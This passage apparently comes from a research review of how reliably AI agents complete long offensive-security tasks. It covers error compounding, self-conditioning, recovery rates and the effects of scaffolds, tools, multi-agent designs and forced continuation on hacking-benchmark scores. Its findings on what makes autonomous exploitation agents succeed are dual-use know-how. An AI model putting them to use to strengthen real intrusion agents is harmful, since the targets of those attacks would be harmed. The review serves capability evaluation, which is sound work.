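Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. But the fit was rough. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that the tasks AI models can do 80% of the time are 4 to 6 times shorter than those they can do half the time, whereas a constant half-life predicts about 3 times. Human results fit a constant half-life less well. Humans succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks, which implies a 6% success rate on 12-hour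 tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%.

In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption that an agent's risk of failure is constant and accepted, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that it falls during a task. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ), where λ sets the time scale and k sets how the risk changes during a task. The risk is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord also warned that the data aren't enough to determine how long a task agents can do with 99% reliability, since two curves that fit about equally well give answers that differ by a factor of 20.

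If the risk of failure per step really did fall during a task, an agent that survived the early stages of an attack would have better odds at each later stage. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves can't establish such a fall, because they mix tasks of different difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half 20%. The average success rate is 51% at 10 steps and 41% at 20 steps, whereas a constant half-life would predict 26% at 20 steps. The risk is constant within every task, but it appears to fall because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks by step 10. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

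Zhao addresses this by running each task more than once. If an agent always solves some tasks of a given length and never solves the others, two runs of the same task always agree. If all tasks of that length are equally hard, two runs agree no more often than chance. Zhao can therefore use the rate of agreement to measure how much difficulty varies and estimate k within tasks.

In METR's data, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling risk of failure for any model. For all five leading models in METR's older data release, the evidence favored a rising risk. The same was true of nine of the ten leading models in the newer release, but of none when Zhao kept only the tasks whose human times METR had measured rather than estimated. Even a rising risk (k above 1) is ambiguous, since it could mean that agents go astray as they work or just that difficulty for an agent grows faster than human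 time. The half-life is still a useful rule of thumb, but it is weak evidence about what happens during a long run.

### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

Sinha and colleagues used a deliberately easy task to study how models perform over the course of a run. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number to each of 100 common words. Each turn, it sees one word and must add that word's number to a running total, which requires no planning or outside knowledge. Among the open-weight Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model's accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns. The models could look up numbers and add them separately with almost no errors, but they struggled to do both while keeping track of the total.

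Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on, whereas the simple model assumes a constant p. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns. When every earlier answer was correct, very large models stayed nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the worse the models did on the next turn, and this effect was no smaller in larger models. The researchers call it self-conditioning.

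Models trained to reason before answering seemed unaffected by earlier mistakes. Qwen3's reasoning versions kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning models could also handle far more additions in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120.

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the problem is not yet solved. It tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that leaving failed attempts in the model's context lowered performance by 10–20%. The new errors tended to resemble the old ones in structure, and outside feedback did not remove the effect. The results may differ from Sinha's because Sinha's reasoning models did not look back at their earlier answers and could add up the original words again instead. An agent inside a network, by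 contrast, often has to rely on its own record of what it has tried and found.

This also weakens the retry calculation, which was based on a second try having the same odds of success as the first. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models that repeat failed actions, cites earlier work showing that a retry goes wrong more often when the model can still see the failed attempt. Clearing the record of that attempt helps, but it also deletes the agent's diagnosis of what went wrong.

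Errors cluster in real runs. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,518 agent runs, most with every step labelled correct or incorrect. In software engineering, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. These numbers don't prove that one error causes the next, because a hard task would also produce several errors in a row. Sinha's rewritten histories are better evidence of causation, but they come from a much more artificial task.

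Clustered errors do not necessarily make long tasks harder. If each step depends only on the one before, the software-engineering figures imply that about 4.8% of all steps are wrong. If those errors were spread evenly, 21% of 32-step runs would have no mistakes. With the clustering that Rahman and colleagues found, 37% would have none, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs. Self-conditioning is harmful when it adds errors that would not otherwise have occurred.

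*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, also concludes that independent errors are a useful starting assumption but not an established law, and that runs tend to go either well or very badly. Kimi K3's results on The Last Ones fit that description, since its one complete run was far above its average.

### How often do agents recover?

Agents recover from many mistakes, but the rate varies widely between settings. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors in runs on desktop and web tasks and found that agents corrected 725 of them without help. Agents corrected 55% of the errors on desktop tasks and 33% on web tasks, though different models did the two sets of tasks.

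Rahman and colleagues used a stricter measure, how often agents still completed the whole task after their first mistake. Agents did so in 30.5% of runs overall, 72% of software engineering runs and 19% of computer use runs. The researchers attribute the difference to feedback, since a failing software test exposes an error that the agent missed. By that logic, a hacking agent should recover more easily from a command that returns an error message than from a wrong belief about the network.

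Agents can hold a wrong belief for a long time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the original fault in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistaken belief appeared before the final failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and the sample contains only failures, so the study can't be used to estimate how often agents catch such errors in general. Still, it suggests that assuming perfect detection, as the 92% figure above does, is far too generous.

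### A direct test of the formula

Wan and colleagues could compare pⁿ with real results because their benchmark includes chains of up to 20 linked subtasks and the same subtasks on their own. If subtasks failed independently, the models should have completed 41% of the 20-subtask chains. They completed 74%, excluding tasks that no model ever solved.

The theory's prediction is far off, partly because of how the chains are graded. A chain's score depends only on its final result and the earlier subtasks that result requires. Successful runs on the longest chains used a median of 14 actions, so many agents evidently did not have to do all 20 subtasks. GPT-5.5 solved 94.9% of the single subtasks and 72.7% of the longest chains, which is what the formula predicts for about six independent steps. The 32 steps of The Last Ones may also behave like fewer independent steps.

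On the longest chains, 77% of failed runs did the work correctly but then gave a faulty final answer. Nearly all of these cases occurred in two of the nine simulated environments, so the main problem was failures concentrated in a few places rather than a steady loss at every step.

Other studies find that reliability falls much less on some kinds of work than on others. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, task structure mattered almost as much as the choice of model. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of 23,392 agent runs, found that every model did worse on longer tasks overall, but that agents earned the same partial-credit score on long document-processing tasks as on short ones. Model size was also a poor predictor of performance on long tasks. Llama 4 Maverick solved 40% of the short tasks and none of the long ones, while Mistral Nemo, with about a thirtieth as many parameters, solved 22% of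 the long ones.

### Missing skill or unreliability?

The compounding model describes an agent that can do every step but sometimes fails. If an agent instead lacks a skill that one step requires, p is zero at that step, and neither retrying nor taking more care on other steps will get it through.

If an agent is unreliable, its runs should fail at a steady rate throughout the attack, with some ending at step 4, others at step 20 and a few finishing. A missing skill should instead stop every run that reaches the step requiring it. The average number of steps completed may not reveal this difference. For example, an agent with a 95% chance of success at each of 32 steps completes 15.3 steps on average, while an agent that never fails before step 16 but cannot do step 16 completes 15.

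AISI plots the average number of completed steps against the tokens spent, and for both of these agents the line would rise and then level off at around 15 steps. AISI also shades the range between the best and worst runs, which would be wide for the unreliable agent and narrow for the other. A list of the steps where each run stopped would be even more informative.

An agent that stops at step 12 in all ten runs may still have the skill for that step. It may need a password that it found at step 3 and didn't record, or it may be acting on a mistaken belief from much earlier. In the failures that Wang and colleagues studied, the median distance between the original fault and the visible failure was two-thirds of the run. GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 could have either explanation.

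Repeated runs of shorter tasks give some evidence of how consistent agents are. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They measured consistency as the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks, where p̂ is the share of runs in which the agent solved the task. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and close to 0 if the agent solves it about half the time. Consistency was low across models. An overall reliability score, which also covered robustness and predictability, had improved only slightly over 24 months of new models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

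Rabanser and colleagues argue that high capability ensures reliability only when accuracy is near perfect. Below that, one agent may fail the same tasks every time while another with the same average accuracy fails unpredictably. Only the first pattern suggests missing skills. But they tested each set of tasks with a single scaffold, so their results don't show how much of the inconsistency comes from the model rather than the scaffold.

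A better experiment for a cyber range would start the agent at the step where it stalls. The evaluator would restore the network to the state a successful run leaves behind and give the agent accurate notes on what it should know by then. If the agent still fails, it probably lacks the skill. If it succeeds, the evaluator can restart it from the same point with its own notes from a stalled run. If it then fails, that would point to a problem with long-horizon coherence. Wan and colleagues' single subtasks come close to this design because each starts from the state left by a successful run. AISI's comparison of open and closed models did not include restarts.

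The accurate notes must not give away the solution to the step, and the evaluator needs many attempts. Ten failures in ten attempts are still compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 straight failures, and even a 5% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can retry freely.

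## Which parts of a scaffold change the result, and by how much?

Security tools and extra attempts have produced the most dependable gains in hacking tests, while elaborate prompts and extra agents have helped in some set-ups and hurt in others. To measure these effects, an evaluator has to change only the scaffold. Few have done that with enough tasks to detect anything but a large difference.

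In an early comparison of scaffolds in 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested two models with four scaffolds each on the 40 hacking puzzles of Cybench. The standard scaffold, "structured bash", makes the model write out its reasoning and plan before each command, while the action-only version has it write only the command. A third version lets the agent control a live terminal session, and a fourth adds web search. Each agent had three attempts at each task, and the best one counted.

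| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Structured bash | 17.5% (7 tasks) | 17.5% (7 tasks) |
| Action-only | 15% (6) | 12.5% (5) |
| Live terminal | 20% (8) | 10% (4) |
| Web search | 20% (8) | 15% (6) |

The live terminal tied for the best result when used with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but had the worst result with GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a terminal or search tool lets an agent do more but also gives it more to manage, which can outweigh the benefit.

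One task is worth 2.5 points, so Claude's best and worst scaffolds differ by two tasks and GPT-4o's by three. Luck could easily produce differences of that size. If the scaffold had no effect and three tasks happened to change result, all three would change in the same direction a quarter of the time. The two models did react in opposite ways again when the agents had subtasks to guide them. With the live terminal, Claude solved 11 tasks instead of 7, including one that had taken the fastest human team just over two hours, while GPT-4o solved 8 instead of 9. But these were the same 40 tasks, so this is only a partial check.

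Extra attempts mattered about as much as the scaffold did. With structured bash, GPT-4o solved five tasks with one attempt and seven with three. Structured bash and the action-only version also differed by two tasks. Anyone who compared one scaffold's best of three attempts with another's single attempt would have mistaken the gain from retrying for an effect of the scaffold.

### Tools and advice

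Larger test sets give clearer results. *NYU CTF Bench* (2024) contains 200 capture-the-flag tasks from a university-level competition that New York University students organise. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* (2026) reports a study of ten models on all 200 tasks. The study includes a factorial experiment, which systematically combines several changes to estimate the effect of each one.

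The biggest effect came from the machine the agent worked on. Switching from Ubuntu, a general-purpose version of Linux, to Kali Linux with more than 100 security tools installed raised the solve rate by 9.5 percentage points, the equivalent of 19 tasks. For comparison, the two best models, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, were seven points apart, at 59% and 52%.

Advice was less useful. Agents that already had a well-equipped machine often did worse with tips for each category of puzzle or with automatic prompting, in which a helper agent writes the opening instructions for each task. So the parts of a scaffold also affect each other, and a tip that helps an agent with few tools may hinder one with many.

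Advice from a database can mislead an agent in a similar way. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li et al., 2026) compared 13 open-source hacking frameworks, all running on DeepSeek v3.2. Six of them could look up attack knowledge in a database. Removing the database significantly improved three of the six, one from 42 points to 57 and another from 83 to 90. Judging by the logs, the search often returned material that didn't match the target, and the agent then pursued the wrong kind of attack. Databases helped reliably only when they held tested material on specific, publicly known flaws.

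Peng and colleagues also removed tools from one framework, and it scored about the same. Different starting points may explain why this seems to contradict the 9.5-point gain from Kali. An agent that keeps its general tools can write a short Python program to replace a missing specialised one, and agents did this in the logged runs, though it worked less well on hard tasks. An agent probably gains a lot from its first useful tools and very little from more once it has many.

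How much tools help also depends on the length of the attack. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold in layers and tested each stage with GPT-5.2. The tests were 104 short web tasks (XBOW), 13 practice machines that the agent had to take over completely, and a simulated company network of five machines (GOAD).

| Scaffold | XBOW | Practice machines (of 13) | GOAD (of 5) |
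|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| + tools and documentation | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| + planner | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| + memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The tools added 14 points on the short tasks but nothing on the network, where all the improvement came from the planner and the memory. The planner estimates how hard each line of attack is and abandons those that look hopeless.

Deng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they read 200 failed runs by five older systems. Better tools would have fixed 68% of the failures on XBOW, where most tasks take one to three steps. On GOAD, where a successful attack takes five to ten steps, 79% of the failures would have remained even with better tools, because the agents had made mistakes such as losing track of a password or committing too early to one approach.

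The GOAD column counts single machines, so a difference of one there is weak evidence. Deng and colleagues added memory last, so its eight points on XBOW are what it adds to an agent that already has tools and a planner. It might add more or less to a basic agent. The "tools" layer also includes a searchable library of attack techniques, so its 14 points don't come from tools alone. Tools can still help on networks. Among the older systems, the only one with specialised tools for this type of network took over two GOAD machines with GPT-5, while the other four took over one each.

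### Five ways to arrange agents

Many builders divide the work among several agents. To test whether this helps, David and Gervais (2026), in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, compared five arrangements with the same prompts, tools and budget limits. They built 20 small vulnerable programs, each with one main flaw: ten web services and ten binary services (compiled C programs). They ran every arrangement on every program with three models, once with the source code available and once without, for a total of 600 runs.

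In every arrangement, an agent first claims that the target has a certain type of flaw, then tries to prove it by exploiting the flaw. A run counts as a validated detection only if the claim is correct and the exploit demonstrably works. An ordinary program without a language model makes that judgement.

The arrangements work as follows:

- Single agent: one agent lists possible flaws in order and tests them one by one until an exploit succeeds.
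- Independent agents: three copies of the single agent work without communicating, and the system keeps the best result.
- Voting: three agents each nominate one flaw. The system tests the winner and, if that fails, the runner-up.
- Central planner: a planner lists possible flaws, but a specialist tests only the first. If the exploit works, another agent checks it again.
- Hybrid: one branch tests the planner's first choice, a second branch tests one alternative, and the system keeps the better result.

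| Arrangement | Validated detection | Cost per finding | Cost per run | Median time to first finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 50.8% | $0.058 | $0.029 | 53 seconds |
| Independent agents | 64.2% | $0.143 | $0.092 | 112 seconds |
| Voting | 45.8% | $0.212 | $0.097 | 98 seconds |
| Central planner | 36.7% | $0.115 | $0.042 | 111 seconds |
| Hybrid | 51.7% | $0.155 | $0.080 | 169 seconds |

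The cost per run is the cost per finding multiplied by the detection rate.

Arrangements that test more claims generally rank higher. The central planner tests one claim and ranks last. Voting and the hybrid test up to two and rank in the middle, close to the single agent, which can test every claim on its list. The independent agents test claims from three lists and rank first.

The planner in this design can't revise a wrong guess, and the final check makes matters slightly worse because it can reject a correct finding but can't redirect the run to another flaw. The poor result is therefore evidence against committing to the first guess, but it is little evidence about planning in general. Planning helped in Deng and colleagues' scaffold, where the planner revisits the plan after every action and can change it.

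These targets also require little planning. Each program is 15 to 44 lines long, and half of all runs ended within 85 seconds.

### Source code and type of target

Access to the source code made a bigger difference than how the agents were arranged. Agents with the code validated 67.0% of flaws and agents without it validated 32.7%, a gap of 34.3 points. The gap between the best and worst arrangements was 27.5 points. Even the central planner, when it had the code, matched the independent agents without it, at 53.3%.

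The type of target mattered more still. Agents validated 74.3% of the flaws in web services and 25.3% of those in binary services. David and Gervais's results for individual targets give the following averages:

| Type of target | With source code | Without source code |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 88% | 61% |
| Binary | 46% | 5% |

An agent with the source code can read what the program does. Without it, the agent has to send requests to the service and infer the program's behavior from the replies, which reveal very little about a binary service. Testing on programs this short probably overstates the benefit of source code, since an agent can quickly read all of it, which it couldn't do with a browser's.

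Every model failed on four of the binary targets under every arrangement, in 30 runs per target. When given the source code, the agents often named the right type of flaw in these programs, 49 times in all, but never exploited it. In the compounding model, the chance of success at the exploitation step was zero, so better coordination could not have helped. Either all three models lacked the skill or the tools they shared were inadequate.

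The choice of model mattered least. Kimi K2, an open-weight predecessor of Kimi K3, validated 52.0% of flaws across all its runs, compared with 50.0% for GPT-5.2 and 47.5% for Claude Opus 4. The difference between Kimi K2 and GPT-5.2 is only four runs out of 200, too small to count as a real lead. But Kimi K2's findings cost less than a fifth as much, at $0.047 each compared with $0.258.

With identical scaffolds, an open-weight model kept up with two closed ones. But the test was not very good at telling models apart, because only 14 of the 20 targets could separate them. No agent could exploit four of the targets, and every agent exploited another two every time. The tasks were also short, and AISI found that open-weight models keep pace with slightly older closed ones on short tasks too.

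### Better coordination or more spending?

The three independent agents found more than the single agent, but they didn't coordinate. Running the single agent three times and keeping the best result would have done the same thing more slowly. The three agents also cost 3.1 times as much per run as the single agent, even though David and Gervais gave every arrangement the same budget limit.

By the figures above, the independent agents made 77 validated detections for about $11.00, and the single agent made 61 for about $3.54. The 16 additional detections therefore cost about 47 cents each, eight times the single agent's average.

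Extra attempts helped most when the agents lacked the source code and had to guess. In that case, the independent agents beat the single agent by 20.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 33.3), compared with 6.7 points (0 to 15) when they had the code. Even the 20-point gain, from 33.3% to 53.3%, was smaller than the pass@k formula would give if all targets were equally hard. Three attempts at a 33.3% chance each would then succeed 70% of the time. The independent agents fell short of that because some targets are so hard that repeated attempts keep failing.

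Voting gives the fairest test of coordination because it cost about the same per run as working independently. In this experiment, agents that voted, pooling their guesses before testing them, scored 18 points lower than agents that worked independently and tested everything.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled token use more directly. They gave single agents and teams of agents the same number of tokens for intermediate reasoning on questions that require combining several facts. The single agents consistently matched or beat the teams.

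Their explanation starts from a result in information theory called the data processing inequality. Suppose Y is the correct answer, X is everything one agent has seen and M is the message it passes to a colleague. Then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; X),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A message can't reveal more about the answer than the evidence behind it, and a short message usually reveals less. The inequality doesn't show that a single agent always wins, because it concerns the information available to an agent and not how well the agent uses it. A model that gets lost in a long history might do better with a colleague's summary. Peng and colleagues found one sign of such a benefit in hacking. On hard tasks, most multi-agent frameworks used fewer tokens per call than single agents, because each agent carried only part of the history. On easy and medium tasks, three of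 the six best frameworks were single agents.

Published comparisons of complete systems can be misleading about how much one part of a scaffold helps. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* lists solve rates on the NYU tasks of 19.0% for D-CIPHER, in which a planner delegates work to other agents, and 13.5% for EnIGMA, which has no such division of labour. *CTFusion* (2026) reports a rerun of both systems on 180 of the tasks, with three attempts per task, in which EnIGMA scored higher with each of three models, by roughly two to five points. D-CIPHER's original 5.5-point lead was evidently due at least partly to differences in how the teams ran their tests.

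D-CIPHER also lets a builder use one model to plan and another to do the work. In the ten-model NYU study, mixing models brought no meaningful benefit, and teams that used the same model throughout consistently beat those that mixed strong and weak models. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) compared several architectures of increasing complexity with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, on 30 web puzzles. Claude Code solved 19, about as many as the specialised designs.

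A larger token budget can also take a single agent further. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models attempted The Last Ones and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system with different token budgets. Performance rose log-linearly with the budget, so each doubling added about the same amount of progress, and it showed no plateau. A team that uses three times as many tokens as a single agent should therefore get further even if coordination adds nothing. Making an agent continue after it stops also uses more tokens, so the extra tokens may explain some of that gain too.

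If a single agent with the same total budget would do as well as a team of agents, the team's apparent advantage comes only from having a larger budget. Few comparisons include such an agent. Without one, it is reasonable to suspect that the budget explains the gain whenever the team's agents work separately and the system picks the best result.

Picking the best of three attempts also requires a reliable way to tell which of them worked, and without one the extra attempts are worth much less. David and Gervais had a program that could confirm an exploit. Peng and colleagues found that 8 of their 13 frameworks reported a false flag on at least one task, usually because an agent had mistaken some other string for the flag.

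### Does the best scaffold depend on the model?

If scaffold effects were additive, the score of model m with scaffold s would be

y(m, s) = μ + aₘ + bₛ,

where μ is the overall average, aₘ is the model's contribution and bₛ is the scaffold's. A change of scaffold would then add the same number of points to every model. If it adds more to one model than to another, the difference between the two gains is called an interaction. On Cybench, the live terminal added 2.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and took away 7.5 from GPT-4o, an interaction of 10 points.

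Interactions are hard to measure because each one combines four noisy scores. If the four errors are independent, the interaction's standard error is twice that of a single score. With 40 tasks and a success rate of 20%, it is about 13 points, which is larger than the Cybench interaction itself. Using the same tasks for every scaffold reduces the error somewhat, but Cybench alone can't show whether the interaction is real. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar problem in customer-service tasks, where changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 27 points but noise between single trials was about 13 points.

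A newer benchmark, *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), shows much larger effects. It tests whether an agent can read the source code of a real program and construct an input that makes the program take a particular path, a skill agents need for finding vulnerabilities. In the main version of the test, the agent gets feedback from a checker on how close it has come. Five Chinese models attempted the 60 tasks with each of two general-purpose scaffolds, Claude Code and Terminus 2.

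| Model | Claude Code | Terminus 2 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 10.0% | 31.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.0% | 3.7% | 31.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 0.0% | 30.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 23.3% | 1.7% | 21.6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 35.0% | 20.7% | 14.3 |

Every model did far better with Claude Code than with Terminus 2, but the gain varied. Claude Code multiplied GLM-5.2's odds of success by about six and V4-Pro's by about two. GLM-5.2 led with Claude Code, while V4-Pro led with Terminus 2. Each agent had only one attempt per task, and some attempts produced no valid score, so the margin of error on each gain is about 15 points. The benefit of Claude Code is well beyond chance for most of the models, but the change in ranking could be due to chance.

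Part of the difference lay in how well the agents used feedback. When Shi and colleagues switched off the checker, GLM-5.1 solved 1.7% of the tasks with both Claude Code and Terminus 2. The checker raised its score to 23.3% with Claude Code but didn't change it with Terminus 2. Making more tool calls didn't help, either. Kimi K2.6 solved 3.7% of the tasks with Terminus 2, using a median of 243 tool calls per run, and 16.7% with Kimi Code, its developer's own scaffold, using a median of 68.

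A developer's own scaffold isn't necessarily the best one for its model. Kimi K2.6 did twice as well with Claude Code as with Kimi Code, and Qwen3.7-Max scored 13.3% with its developer's scaffold and 30.0% with Claude Code. Shi and colleagues draw only a narrow conclusion from comparing Terminus 2 with the developers' scaffolds, because that comparison covers just two models.

The best prompting style also depends on the model, though mostly on hard tasks. In *Reveree* (2026), a study of reverse engineering, four styles scored within three points of each other on an easy set of puzzles. On the harder NYU tasks, the OpenAI models did best with ReAct, which alternates reasoning and action. But Anthropic's Opus 4.7 solved 50% with ReAct and 55% with Reflexion, which has the agent reflect on its earlier mistakes.

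Deng and colleagues argue that such differences fade as models improve. When they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in five older hacking systems, the relative gap between the best and worst system on XBOW halved. But the gap in percentage points shrank only from 12 to 9, and the scores of four of those systems still spanned 11 points with GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode. The upgrade to GPT-5 also raised one system's score by 15 points and another's by 6, and changed which system scored highest, which would not happen if the effects of model and scaffold simply added together.

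The best-controlled evidence that scaffolds matter little comes from ordinary programming. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a test of three open-weight models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling, with three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in results, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. If the agents solved about half the tasks, those last two figures mean that a typical model's solve rate was about 8 percentage points from the overall average and a typical scaffold's about 3. The scaffold had more effect on token use, though how much depended on the model. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million whichever scaffold it had.

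*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found a similar result. Four models attempted 58 chains of programming requests with a minimal scaffold and with three fuller ones, and none of the fuller scaffolds raised any model's success rate on a first attempt. But one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, broke existing features more often with the fuller scaffolds, in 36–62% of the chains compared with 26% with the minimal scaffold.

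Earlier programming results showed bigger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code on the same benchmark, and differences of up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. Some of these figures come from separate evaluations, which may have differed in budget and other settings as well as scaffold, whereas the 642-task comparison used one fixed protocol.

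These results may mean that most competent scaffolds perform about equally well on familiar work such as fixing bugs, but that a poor match between model and scaffold can still ruin a result. Two models that solve 30% and 23% of tasks with Claude Code solve 0% and 2% of the same tasks with Terminus 2, which looks like a poor match. The choice of scaffold may also matter more for hacking than for programming, because hacking depends more on specialised tools and on feedback from an unfamiliar system, but no study has run the same models and scaffolds on both.

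The size of a scaffold's effect therefore depends on the model, although a large effect often has the same direction across models, as it did for all five models with Claude Code. If a scaffold adds ten points to a closed model's score, an evaluator can't assume it will add ten to an open-weight model's.

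## Why do agents stop early or lose their way, and can better context management help?

Agents often stop early because they conclude, sometimes wrongly, that they can get no further. They lose their way when facts they found earlier drop out of their working memory, or when a mistaken conclusion stays in it. A scaffold can address both problems by making the agent continue and by controlling how much of its history it sees. In the most thorough test of these changes on hacking tasks, two open-weight models got substantially further. Most of the gain came from making the agents continue. For the model with more complete data, the gain was about half as large on harder tasks.

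### Stopping with most of the budget left

In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro on ExploitBench, where an agent can earn up to 16 flags on the way to a full exploit of a browser flaw. Each model had up to 2,000 turns per task, almost seven times the benchmark's usual 300.

No run used all its turns, so raising the budget to 20,000 turns would have changed nothing. Under the benchmark's original rule, a run ends as soon as the model sends a reply that doesn't call a tool, such as a message that it has finished or that further progress is impossible. Such replies ended 119 of DeepSeek's 123 runs and 114 of MiMo's 123. The other 13 runs ended in errors or hit a limit on context length or reply length.

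Closed models give up early too. *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark of 898 known vulnerabilities, allowed each agent two hours per task. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes per task and exploited 7 of the vulnerabilities, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, averaged 67 minutes and exploited 15. In the run logs, Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often quit after judging that a vulnerability was impossible to exploit. Some of those judgments may have been right, since nobody has shown that all 898 are exploitable, and all the agents in the study together exploited 239.

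Early stops also make it hard to tell what limits an agent. Lee and Brumley, who built ExploitBench, argued that the publicly available models were limited by reasoning ability rather than budget, because stalled runs had widely varying numbers of turns left. But an agent that decides to stop always leaves turns unused, whether it has reached the limit of its ability or misjudged where it stands. An evaluator has to make the agent continue to find out which.

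### What happens when the agent has to continue?

Kang and colleagues changed the scaffold in two ways. Whenever the model stopped calling tools, the scaffold sent a standard message asking it to keep working. And when the history reached 850,000 tokens, close to the models' limit of a million, the model wrote a summary and started again with only the task and the summary in its context. The model's files and the target stayed as they were.

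DeepSeek's average rose from 3.07 flags to 4.90, and MiMo's from 3.02 to 5.39, though MiMo's averages rest on a single run per task. These gains are large relative to the low starting averages, but an average of about five flags is still far from a working exploit. Five of the 16 flags are in the two lowest tiers, which cover reaching the flawed code and triggering the flaw.

Of the runs that continued after a first stop, 53 of 116 with DeepSeek and 22 of 41 with MiMo earned at least one more flag. The rest earned none.

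Kang and colleagues also split the 41 tasks by difficulty. They treated the 21 on which Anthropic's Mythos Preview had achieved full code execution as easier and the other 20 as harder. Continuing added 2.44 flags to DeepSeek's average on the easier tasks but only 1.20 on the harder ones. The original stopping rule had therefore understated the model's ability, and a low score under that rule is weak evidence of what a determined user could get from the model. But extra turns helped less where the exploits were harder to build, as one would expect if the model also lacked some of the necessary skill.

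ExploitBench's scoring makes continuing look safer than it often is. An agent keeps every flag it earns, so more turns can raise its score but can't lower it. *Termination Lag* (2026), a study of coding agents that solve a problem early and then keep working, cites evidence that in ordinary programming, later edits can undo a correct fix. In a real intrusion, extra actions could also set off an alarm or break the agent's existing access.

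Lee and Brumley had already tried a milder form of this within their 300-turn limit. Their coaching asked an agent to continue if it stopped, but it also told agents to submit their work more often and to wrap up near the end. The effect varied greatly between models:

- OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached the middle tier of the benchmark on 22 of the 41 flaws with coaching and 13 without it.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it on 8 with coaching and 16 without.
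- Opus 4.7 reached it on 12 either way.

Gemini's drop may be partly technical, because its coached runs had about three times as many connection failures. GPT-5.5 did almost as well without coaching when Lee and Brumley ran it in Codex, OpenAI's agent program, which manages the model's context. It reached the middle tier on 20 flaws, at about $10 a run instead of $51.

### Why do the gains shrink?

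DeepSeek made most of its progress early. It earned an average of 1.57 flags between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. Over the same period, stop replies rose from 1% to 42% of its turns. Each one used up a turn without doing any work. MiMo showed the same trends, although it tried to stop less often than DeepSeek.

The stop replies also came in bursts. Kang and colleagues counted a burst when at least 4 of an agent's last 20 replies were stop replies. In 96.1% of cases, DeepSeek earned no further flags between the first burst in a stretch of work and its next summary. For MiMo, the figure was 99.6%. In one DeepSeek run, the agent kept announcing that it was done and eventually began repeating the same sentence.

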